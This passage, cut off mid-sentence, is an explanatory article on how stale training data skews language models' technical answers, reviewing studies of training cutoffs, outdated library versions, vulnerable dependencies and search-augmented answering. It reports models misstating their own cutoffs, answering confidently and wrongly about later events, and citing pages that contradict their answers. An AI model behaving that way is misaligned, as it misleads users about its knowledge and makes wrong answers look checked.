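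Their measure of a match was perplexity, which turns the probability of a text into an average per word:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

A text has a perplexity of 2 if a model gives each word a probability of 1/2, and a perplexity of 10 if each word gets 1/10. A lower perplexity means that training made the text more predictable to the model. So if the 2019 version of a page has a perplexity of 8 and the 2023 version has 9, the model's knowledge is closer to the 2019 version.

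Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening of each version through models with public or well-described training data and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. For each month, they dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

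For three models trained on the Pile dataset, the method estimated an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, a later model, had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023.

The researchers searched the training data to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in batches. A 2023 batch contained many Wikipedia pages as they stood years earlier, some as far back as 2016, because other websites had copied them and never updated the copies.

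Software that removes duplicates should have caught these copies, but it often missed those that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. Another collection, RefinedWeb, excluded all of wikipedia.org by design, yet a model trained on it still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020.

A comparison between two versions of one model supports this explanation. The Pile included three copies of its 2020 Wikipedia snapshot. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the Pile with the repeats removed, its effective cutoff was earlier, because the extra copies no longer outweighed the older pages.

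These models are old, and companies may now sort their data by date more carefully, but the next few models still had the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on five models with data up to December 2023. The best-matching versions of Wikipedia were from between September 2018 and November 2020.

Software manuals resemble Wikipedia in that maintainers rewrite the same page for each release, while copies and tutorials based on earlier versions stay online. News articles accumulate instead, each describing a new event. When Cheng and colleagues tested some of the older models on *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the crawled data ended. A model can therefore have fairly recent knowledge of events and much older knowledge of how to call a function.

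### Testing models with dated questions

Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every word, which companies don't generally provide for their best models. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They drew on about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions, and kept 1,713, or about seven per week, whose answers nobody could have known before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a certain morning. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

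To find where knowledge runs out, software looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It starts from the idea that one average should describe the whole series, and adds a break only if that improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. Take ten weekly scores:

2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

Their average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 8. With a break after the fifth week, the averages before and after it are 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared distances from them add up to 1.6. The break lowers the sum by 6.4, so the software keeps it if the penalty is less than 6.4.

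Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its own cutoff. For some models, all the dates agreed. For others they were years apart:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
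| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest example of a misleading cutoff date. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 for events from September 2023 onward, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI states. It still tried to answer about two-thirds of the questions about these later events, and most of its answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, which is much safer for the user.

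A model's published cutoff date is more reliable than the model's own claim about it. Grok-4's claimed cutoff was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's, September 2021, was nearly three years too early. A likely reason is that a model's training text contains many statements about earlier models' cutoffs and few about its own. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

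The breaks in February 2023 are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average before that month, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added a more limited selection of later text. That may be right, but in their results at least eleven models from nine companies have a break within the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a stage of training at the same time. Perhaps the questions became harder then, or fewer news pages published after that reached the collections that all these companies use. The final breaks differ from model to model, so they are better evidence about each model's own data.

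The questions are also about news, from outlets such as the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A similar test for software would use dated library releases, and its breaks could fall at different dates. For a rough check of a single library, a user can turn search off and ask the model for the newest version it can describe and what changed in it. If the project's site shows that version came out 14 months ago, the model's knowledge of that library is probably at least 14 months old.

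### Which year is it?

A model also needs some idea of the present date to work out that its knowledge may be stale. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested for this by asking the model for the current year. They also gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured which verb was most likely to come next. The verb should be "was" after 1960 and "will" after a year far in the future. The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which present and future forms together are more likely than past forms.

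In 13 base models, the year implied by grammar was off from the end of the training data by only about ten months on average, while the Wikipedia matches for the same models were off by 2.7 years. The two tests measure different things. Old pages have a lot of influence on how a model predicts a Wikipedia page will begin, but they hardly ever mention recent years, so they have little influence on the verb it predicts after "In 2022 there".

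Asking for the year directly gave scattered answers at that stage. After the models had trained on examples of good replies, they settled on the year in which that later training data ended. A model with no other information about the date will therefore tend to answer as if its training had ended today. (People make a similar mistake when they assume that the model is up to date.)

Developers can put the real date in the model's input, as Meta does with its Llama 3 models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained to use a date given this way gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Results varied among larger models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the right year and shifted its verb tenses for 53% of the years.

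The date is still worth including in the input. A model given the date December 2026 can work out that months have passed since its cutoff and that a search might be wise. But the date contains no information about changes to any library, and if function names work like verbs, it may do little to change habits that the model formed from millions of pages. Nobody has shown that models choose between old and new function names the way they choose between "was" and "will", though both choices depend on what usually comes next in the training text.

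### An example with 50,000 old files

Suppose the change in question C came before the model's cutoff rather than after it. By the cutoff, the old call, fetch(url, timeout), appears in 50,000 files in the training data, and the new one, fetch(url, deadline), in 500. The model has had every chance to learn the new form. If it simply reproduced the frequencies, it would write the new form with a probability of

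500 / (50,000 + 500) ≈ 0.0099

or about once in 101 answers. If the software always picks the likeliest word, the new form never appears. It can also disappear when the software discards improbable words before picking one.

The evidence on verbs suggests that real models stay close to the frequencies in their training data, though they don't simply copy them. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often past, present and future verbs followed each year in samples of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model whose main training had two stages. In the large first stage, the counts for the exact phrase implied that the current year was 2020, and two sizes of the model gave 2021 and 2022. In the smaller second stage, which used selected text, the counts implied 2024, and the models' answers moved to 2023 and 2024. So a modest amount of newer text can have a large effect if it comes late in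 training.

Users can improve the odds by naming the version. Say the change came in version 4.0, that 300 of the 500 new files mention "4.0", and that only 100 of the old ones do, mostly in complaints that the call no longer works. Among files that mention the version, the new form has a share of

300 / (300 + 100) = 0.75

and the likeliest answer is now the right one. This also explains how a model can describe a change correctly when asked about it and then ignore it when writing code. A question about version 4.0 makes the release notes relevant, while "How do I set a time limit in fetch?" resembles the 50,000 old files.

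Waiting for the next model may not help much either. Suppose every month brings 1,000 more files with the new call and 200 more with the old one, from people who copy outdated tutorials. After t months the two are level when

500 + 1,000t = 50,000 + 200t

which gives t ≈ 62, or just over five years. Until then, a model that followed the counts would keep writing "timeout" whatever cutoff its developer stated, and researchers have found a lag of this kind in the library versions that real models recommend.

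## What outdated training data does to technical answers

Whether such a lag does any harm depends on what changed in the meantime. The Python library NumPy has a function that estimates the area under a curve by adding up trapezoids. For years its name was trapz. Version 2.0 introduced the name trapezoid and deprecated the old one, which means that trapz still worked but printed a warning. The release notes from NumPy for version 2.4.0 then list trapz among the functions that the maintainers removed. For the points 0, 1, 4 and 9 the area is 0.5 + 2.5 + 6.5 = 9.5, and the two names behave like this:

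```python
import numpy as np
y = [0, 1, 4, 9]

np.trapz(y)      # 1.26: 9.5    2.0 to 2.3: 9.5 and a warning    2.4: error
np.trapezoid(y)  # 1.26: error  2.0 to 2.3: 9.5                  2.4: 9.5
```

So np.trapz is a stale answer for someone on NumPy 2.4 but a good one for someone on 1.26. Many projects stay on old versions for years because upgrading can break them, so a model has to give the form that matches the user's version, which may not be the newest.

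### Four kinds of error

Suppose the user has NumPy 2.5.0, which came out in June 2026 and added descending sorts (NumPy, 2026). A model with outdated or jumbled knowledge could go wrong in four ways.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of a new feature | Sorting in ascending order, then reversing the list | Works, with an extra step |
| Recommending a removed feature | np.trapz(y) | Stops with an error |
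| Mixing versions | np.trapz(y) and a built-in descending sort in the same program | Fails on every version of NumPy |
| Inventing a name | np.trapezium(y) | Stops with an error |

The program that mixes np.trapz with the descending sort can't run on any version of NumPy, because the maintainers removed trapz in 2.4 and added the descending sort in 2.5. NumPy has never had a function called np.trapezium, though the name looks reasonable because "trapezium" is the British word for a trapezoid.

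A later training cutoff should reduce errors about new and removed features, because the training data can cover those changes. But it also adds another version that the model can mix up with earlier ones, and it does little to prevent invented names for functions that hardly anyone discusses.

Some version changes produce no error. In NumPy 1.26, adding the plain number 3.0 to a 32-bit number gives a 64-bit result, but in 2.0 it gives a less precise 32-bit result. The NumPy 2.0.0 release notes list changes to the rules that determine a result's precision. According to the notes, 1.26 may not have printed warnings about some of the other changes in 2.0.0.

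### Functions that change and functions that don't

In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had seven models complete real Python functions. When a model used either a deprecated function or its replacement, it chose the deprecated one 25 to 37% of the time, and 70 to 90% of the time if the surrounding code was out of date. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) set 328 problems that each specified a library version, and the best models solved about half.

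Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, published a much larger test in June 2026. It has about 125,000 items and covers 29 versions of three Python libraries: NumPy, SciPy (scientific computing) and PyTorch (machine learning). The researchers chose the versions that public projects on GitHub most often specify, many of which are years old. There are three tasks:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in code from a real project. One item breaks off at "model = torch." and the answer is "compile".
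- **API identification.** The model receives the start of a function's full name and a description with the name blanked out. For "scipy.fft." and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform, the answer is "ifht".
- **Signature recall.** The model receives a function's name and a library version, and has to write out all the parameters from memory.

To establish the right answers, the researchers installed each library version, listed its contents, and compared the list with the official documentation. They call an API stable if it stayed the same in every version they covered, and evolving if a release added, removed or changed it. The share of evolving APIs ranged from 33% to 71%, depending on the library. The 13 models answered without tools and, in the main test, without reasoning first.

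| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Cipollone and colleagues combine the two columns into one score. If S is the stable score and E the evolving score,

score = 2SE/(S + E) − ½ × (spread of E across versions) − ½ × (rate of wrong-version answers)

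The fraction is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on evolving and stable APIs. It stays close to the lower score, so strong results on stable APIs can't make up for weak ones on evolving APIs. For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean is about 89.1, and subtracting the two deductions of 2.0 and 1.0 leaves about 86. GPT-5.5 comes second with 85.1, mainly because its results vary more from version to version.

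The models did about equally well on old and new releases when the APIs were stable, but on evolving APIs they did worse the newer the release was. With PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones, by 7.5 points for the oldest release and 24.8 points for the newest.

### Why a later cutoff is not enough

Training cutoffs explain only part of the models' lower scores on newer releases. The researchers sorted the releases by how long before or after each model's cutoff they appeared. For models whose cutoff fell in the middle of the release history, scores on evolving APIs dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. More than a third of the decline therefore happened on releases that the models could have learned about. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the test, but their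 gap between stable and evolving APIs still grew toward the newest releases.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training. That fits the fetch example, in which old files far outnumbered new ones. On the day of the cutoff, the latest release always has the least code written for it. Moving the cutoff forward by a year captures more examples of last year's release, but by then there is a newer release with few examples.

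The researchers call the problem "structural" and say that neither larger models nor more recent training has closed the gap. "Structural" may be too strong, since the gap fell by more than half between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, from 12.2 points to 5.6. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the test and probably do better still, but nothing in these results suggests that the newest releases will stop being the hardest for them.

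### What naming the version does

For API calling, giving the model a description of the missing function along with the code raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version, in a line such as "requires: torch==2.2", brought no clear further gain.

Both results need some care. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the first to supplying documentation, but the description they supplied had the function's name blanked out and left out its parameters. Much of the gain may have come from clarifying what the programmer wanted. Such a description can help a model produce a function name from its training data, but it can't supply a name that has changed since then.

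The version line could correct few errors, because for most models only about 1% of the answers on evolving APIs named a function from another version. The most common mistake was naming a different real function, followed by naming one that doesn't exist. The researchers suspect that models without version-specific knowledge fall back on familiar functions that exist in nearly every version, which would make the missing knowledge hard to detect.

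Asking a model to recall a function's signature shows the confusion more directly, because the model has to list every parameter. The prompt always states the version. Among the parameters that GPT-5.1 listed for PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 61.5% were right, 12.2% belonged to a different version, and 26.3% appeared in no version's signature. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 87.1%, 6.3% and 6.5%. Some parameters in the last group may still work, since Python functions can accept parameters that their signatures don't list. Models made far fewer such mistakes when they wrote a function call, because a call needs only a few of the parameters and they could use the ones they recalled most reliably.

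Naming the version looked more effective in the fetch example only because of the assumption that most of the new files mentioned "4.0". In real code, a version number rarely appears next to the call it affects, so naming the version probably helps much less. It is still worth doing, since a model with a search tool can look up that version's documentation.

### Which versions models recommend

In LibEvoBench the version was part of the question. Often a model picks it instead, for example when someone asks for a program and a list of the libraries to install. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, studied those choices with PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025 that involve 267 Python libraries. They put the questions to ten models in May's published study, using two kinds of prompt:

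- In **inline mode**, the model had to write a version next to each library it loaded, as in "import requests # version==2.31.0".
- In **explicit mode**, it wrote the program and a separate requirements.txt file, the usual place for a Python project to list its libraries and their versions.

The mode names are a little misleading, because models mostly left out versions in explicit mode. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries inline but only 6% in the separate file. When a model gave no version, the researchers used the newest release as of February 2026.

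The versions that models wrote inline were old, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, depending on the model. Models also tended to give the same versions. The popular library requests, which fetches web pages, has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the versions given for it were 2.31.0. About 11% of the inline versions did not match any published release. For instance, several models specified version 4.8.0 of the image-processing library OpenCV, whose real releases have names like 4.8.0.74.

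Both ends of the 9-to-31-month range are uncertain because the researchers got those two models' cutoffs by asking the models themselves, a method that can be wrong by years. Kimi-K2.5 had the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest. GPT-5.4 is a more reliable example because OpenAI publishes its cutoff, August 2025. The median version it recommended was about 16 months older than that.

### Known security holes

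An old version can work and still have security flaws. The researchers checked every version against a public database of these flaws. In inline mode, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. Most of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical. For each model, 72 to 91% of the distinct vulnerabilities were already public before its training cutoff.

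Those percentages overstate how often models choose unsafe versions. Wang and colleagues describe them as shares of the tasks in which a model specified versions, but their formula divides by all 1,000 tasks, including those where the model named no version and the researchers filled in the newest release. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version in the results, appears 400 times. It is newer than nearly all the models' training data, so most of those appearances probably come from the researchers' default. The sample also excluded libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities, and a flaw in a library doesn't affect a program that never uses the flawed part.

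Comparing the two modes shows more clearly what the models' choices add. The last column shows how many of 724 programs from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, passed their tests with the resulting versions.

| Model and mode | Libraries given a version | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, inline | 95.2% | 46.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4, explicit | 6.5% | 28.1% | 47.9% |
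| Claude Sonnet 4.6, inline | 88.4% | 50.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, explicit | 15.5% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, inline | 91.3% | 50.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, explicit | 8.5% | 30.6% | 51.4% |

Even with the newest releases, 28.1% of GPT-5.4's tasks were exposed. The share rose to 46.2% when the model chose the versions itself, so old versions account for roughly 18 percentage points. The comparison is approximate because the model wrote different programs in the two modes.

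### Programs that won't install

As the last column of the table shows, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the tests in inline mode. Most of their programs never reached the tests because the libraries would not install. Sometimes the library versions a model chose conflicted with one another or were too old for Python 3.12, the version used in the tests. Python 3.12 no longer includes distutils, a component that many older libraries need during installation.

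The results therefore depended heavily on the version of Python itself. With inline versions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 88% of the BigCodeBench programs installed and passed an automatic check of their calls on Python 3.10, but only 22% did on Python 3.12. This is the mixing error on a larger scale, since each version may work by itself but the combination fails.

To test whether the programs or the version numbers were at fault, the researchers took tasks that had failed to install and, without changing the code, replaced the failing version with one of the three releases before it or the three after it. This fixed 17 to 55% of the failures, depending on the model. The true share is probably higher because they tried so few versions. For GPT-5.4, though, the change fixed only 11 of 64 failures, so other causes may matter more for that model.

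In the explicit mode, where most libraries were the newest releases, 92% of GPT-5.4's BigCodeBench programs installed and passed the automatic check on Python 3.12. The check can miss changed behaviour, and more than half of the programs that reached their tests failed them for various reasons. Still, the 92% pass rate suggests that the calls models write for common tasks usually exist in current releases, even though the version numbers they recommend are old.

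### Instructions and version lists

A natural remedy is to ask the model to be careful. The researchers tried adding an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In a separate run, they gave the model a list of suitable versions, which they had prepared from the vulnerability database. For 91% of libraries the list had a release with no known flaws, and for the rest it had the release with the fewest. These are the shares of tasks with a known vulnerability in inline mode:

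| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid flaws | Given a version list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction hardly helped because it contained no new information. To follow it, a model would have to recall which flaws affect version 2.31.0 of requests, but most pages that mention that version are tutorials and project files that don't discuss security, and many predate the discovery of the flaw. The list supplied the missing facts, so the model only had to copy them. Some vulnerabilities remained because a few libraries had no release without known flaws and because models added libraries that were not on the list.

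The list also fixed most of the installation failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from passing 7.3% of the BigCodeBench tests to 45.9%, while GPT-5.4, which had few such failures, fell from 48.6% to 46.7%.

This is consistent with LibEvoBench, where supplying a version made no difference. In that test, the model had to recall what was different about the version, whereas in PinTrace it could pass the number to the installer without knowing what the version contained.

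For someone who wants a working program, the simplest option is to ignore the model's version numbers. Python's installer picks a recent compatible release if no version is specified, and a tool like pip-audit, which Wang and colleagues recommend, can check the installed packages for known vulnerabilities. For an existing project, the user can paste the version list from its files into the chat.

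### Would tools and reasoning solve the problem?

The main objection to these tests is that they resemble a closed-book exam. A coding agent in late 2026 can reason before it answers, search the web, inspect the installed library and run the program. A model that fails LibEvoBench might do well under those conditions.

Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent writes hundreds of calls in one go and looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If an API change is missing from the model's training data, the model uses the older call. That call often still runs, so nothing prompts a search.

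They tested part of this reply by switching reasoning on. Scores rose, but reasoning can't supply a parameter name that the model never learned, and the gap between stable and evolving PyTorch APIs still widened toward the newest release. For GPT-5.1, the gap grew from 5.2 points to 21.7 with reasoning and from 7.5 to 24.8 without it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 4.7 to 10.9 with reasoning and from 5.6 to 11.5 without it.

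Sonnet 4.6 was also given a web-search tool for 16,444 API-calling items, but it never searched. The prompt did little to encourage searching, since it included the instruction "Output ONLY the replacement text, nothing else". The items were also short completions, and the model had got most of them right without help. The result shows that a model can leave a search tool unused, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with an ordinary request and freedom to work.

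The reply is strongest for mistakes that cause no error and weaker for those that do. If a program calls np.trapz on NumPy 2.4, it stops, and the error message shows the agent or the user what to look up. When Misra and colleagues gave models the error from a simple test after a failed attempt, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. They also compared agents that could run code with agents that couldn't, and the ability to run code helped in eight of nine set-ups. In Question C, calling fetch with the old "timeout" parameter should also fail the first time anyone runs it, so the stale answer wastes only a few minutes.

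A deprecated function that still works is usually harmless for now, although the next upgrade may break it. Problems that don't stop the program are more worrying. An old version of requests installs without an error even if it has a security hole, and the changed precision in NumPy 2.0 affects a calculation without stopping it. An agent that reacts only to errors would miss both problems. Developers can instruct the agent to run a security check or read the release notes routinely, which is a practical solution that doesn't require updating the model.

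Many technical answers contain no code to run. If a model answering without search gives the old default for Red Hat's delayed-acknowledgement timer, no error message will reveal the mistake. The user has to suspect that the figure could have changed and ask the model to check the current manual. This helps only if the model follows the manual over its training data when the two conflict.

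## Do current documents correct an outdated model?

A current document can correct a stale answer only if a search-augmented model runs a search, writes a query that fits the question, gets the right page back, opens it, and bases its answer on the page instead of its training. If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Real systems can do better because a model can search again after a poor result.

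Researchers call a disagreement between the documents in a model's input and what it learned in training a context-memory conflict. In question C, the release notes contain "deadline", while thousands of files in the training data contained "timeout". The conflict arises only if the release notes reach the model, and a step well before that can fail.

### Deciding to search

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested whether models search when they need to. The paper's August 2026 revision used 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training, such as who currently runs a certain company. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic could search up to twice per question. They searched on 87.5 to 93.9% of the questions and got all the others wrong.

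Kale worded these questions with cues such as "currently", which question C lacks. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how such cues affect how often models search in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 1% of the general questions. On the news questions, they searched 98 to 99% of the time if the question contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and 77 to 82% of the time if it didn't. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with a cue and 2% of those without. It often chose "not enough information" even when it had a search tool, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a right answer.

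Pathirage and Srijomkwan call their study preliminary. They ran each question once and found afterwards that the models had not all received the same instructions. Still, the cues had a large enough effect to justify adding "in the current release" to question C.

Coding agents can also fail to use available documentation. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, describes testing agents in January 2026 on features too new to be in their training data. Without documentation, the agents passed 53% of the tests. Vercel then packaged the documentation as a skill that agents could open when needed. In 56% of cases they never opened it, and the pass rate stayed at 53%. Explicitly instructing the agents to use the skill raised the rate to 79%.

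The best results came from putting a short index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a project file that is always included in the agent's input. With the index and an instruction to prefer the documentation to training data, the agents passed all the tests. They still had to open the right file, but they no longer had to recognize that a task required documentation. Vercel makes the framework and wrote the tests, so the perfect score may not carry over to other libraries.

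*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) suggests why a project file works so well. In 557 real coding sessions, agents read or wrote documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes made up 60.5% of these interactions, and API references only 1.3%. Only 7.5% of consultations followed a failure, so an agent that gets an error from an outdated call may try the code again without checking the documentation.

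An unnecessary search does fairly little harm. Kale also asked 783 questions about older facts that the models could have learned in training. When GPT-5 mini searched, it corrected 246 wrong answers (about 41% of the questions it searched on) and replaced 26 right answers with wrong ones (about 4%). These results are much better than the 17% and 10% that Mallen and colleagues found in 2022, when they gave GPT-3 a single retrieved paragraph.

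### The query and the results

Searching did not guarantee a right answer. The last column of this table shows how the model did on the 288 changed facts when Kale's software searched Google for every question and gave the model a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results.

| Model | Searched | Right with its own search | Right with Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
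| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The comparison favours Google because Kale chose questions that an ordinary web search answers in its first one or two results. But a person with a search engine would have answered those questions in seconds, and the models' own search tools lost 19 to 25 points on them.

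Two annotators reviewed a sample of cases where a model had searched and still answered wrongly. For the changed facts, they attributed 39 to 47% of the errors to a poor query, depending on the model, and 40 to 53% to poor or outdated sources. In only 7 to 16% did the model have good evidence and misuse it. (GPT-5's three shares add up to 107%, so at least one of them is wrong.) In one case of a poor query, a model was asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, searched for "OKF CEO" without the year, and named a later chief executive.

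A second search seldom fixed a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini was right 84% of the time when it searched once and 68% when it searched twice, probably because it searched again mainly on the harder questions. Access to search also made the models overconfident. On the older facts, the average gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy rose from 10 points without search to 27 with it. How sure a model sounds after searching is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

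Research agents can leave dates out of their search queries. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) compared several legal research agents built on the same model. The ordinary agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries that explicitly mentioned time, and their answers tended to reflect the law at the model's training cutoff. After reinforcement learning on dated legal questions, the model wrote 502 such queries, and its answers matched the law of the relevant date much more often. The training rewarded correct answers without teaching the model how to word queries.

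Searching can also return documents that are too new. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about laws as they stood before an amendment, and those with web search did much better on recent law than on older law. This is probably because search tools favour newer pages and return the current version of a statute, though the researchers describe their evidence for a recency bias as mixed. Similarly, someone still using NumPy 1.26 may need np.trapz, but a search may return the manual for a release that no longer has it. The paper recommends a collection of dated versions that software can filter, which is the legal equivalent of a version-matched document store.

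### Answering from the snippet

The best evidence about what happens after a search comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which uses 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff among its models. The facts cover drug labels, company revenues, athletes' clubs, deaths, company officers and chemical hazards, but not software. Each has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes.

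Of the questions it answered, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, got 23.3% right from memory and 93.5% right with its own search tool. This large improvement supports the basic case for search-augmented models. Luna searched every time the tool was available, perhaps because every prompt stated the date.

Yet Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page, relying on the titles and snippets in the search results. In one case, the researchers gave the date as August 8, 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, with a link to an old article on PayPal's own site.

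To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues saved ten search results for each fact and gave the same ten to seven model configurations. The share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for the small model qwen3-8b. Luna's own share was only 9.9% in this setting, so the habit depends on the search tool as well as the model. Over all seven configurations, the results were:

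| What the model did | Stale answers |
|---|---|
| Answered from snippets alone | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% |

The models themselves may explain part of this difference, because qwen3-8b had the lowest accuracy and also opened the fewest pages. A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that reading the page helps. For each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs, the researchers asked models to check a claim that named the old club. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 false claims, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the same page was already in its input. The count for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. For qwen3-8b it fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so a model can still accept an outdated claim when the right page is in its input.

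Snippets mislead in different ways on different subjects. For athletes' clubs, they contained the current club for 72% of the facts and the old one for 70%, so a model that read only the snippets often saw both. For drug labels, they contained the new clause for only 5 of 62 facts, because it lies deep in a long document. Snippets would probably miss a renamed parameter in a library's release notes for the same reason. A user who wants the model to read the whole page can paste in its address and ask for the line that mentions the parameter, such as "timeout".

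### Citations that contradict the answer

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools to identify the sources of news excerpts, and the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Yet readers tend to assume that an answer with a link has been checked.

Walters and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations, which they define as links to a page that contradicts the answer. They found them in 2.6% of Luna's graded answers with its own search tool. On questions that asked for sources, 27 of 33 stale answers had an unfaithful citation, compared with 6 of 694 current answers.

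In most of those stale answers, the linked page contained the correction. Readers have to read the relevant passage to find it, because a link to an official site looks just as credible when the answer above it is wrong.

Ordinary chats may go worse than these figures suggest. Most of the prompts required a final line with a fixed choice of answers, including "CANNOT VERIFY", and few people ask technical questions that way. In a test without search, this line lowered the rate at which Luna accepted false claims by 17.5 points.

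### How the old answer can win

It is puzzling that qwen3-8b accepted 8 false claims even when it was given the right page. Walters and colleagues examined the internals of three open models to find out what happens in such cases.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each adjusting the numbers from the layer before. Normally the model converts only the last layer's output into word probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

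The test prompts contained a short list of facts about an athlete, one of them out of date, followed by the athlete's current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the list gave his club as Newcastle United and the page gave it as Barcelona. When qwen3-8b answered correctly, the new club moved ahead in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When it failed, the new club was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern. In gemma-4-31b, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

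So even in the failures, the page had affected the computation. It raised the score of the new club, but it did far less to lower the score of the old one than it did in the successful cases. Some invented numbers for question C show why this matters. Suppose that before the model reads the release notes, "timeout" has a score of 5 and "deadline" a score of 1, and that the notes raise "deadline" to 4.5. Scores become probabilities by the same formula as in retrieval, so if "timeout" stays at 5, the probability of "deadline" is

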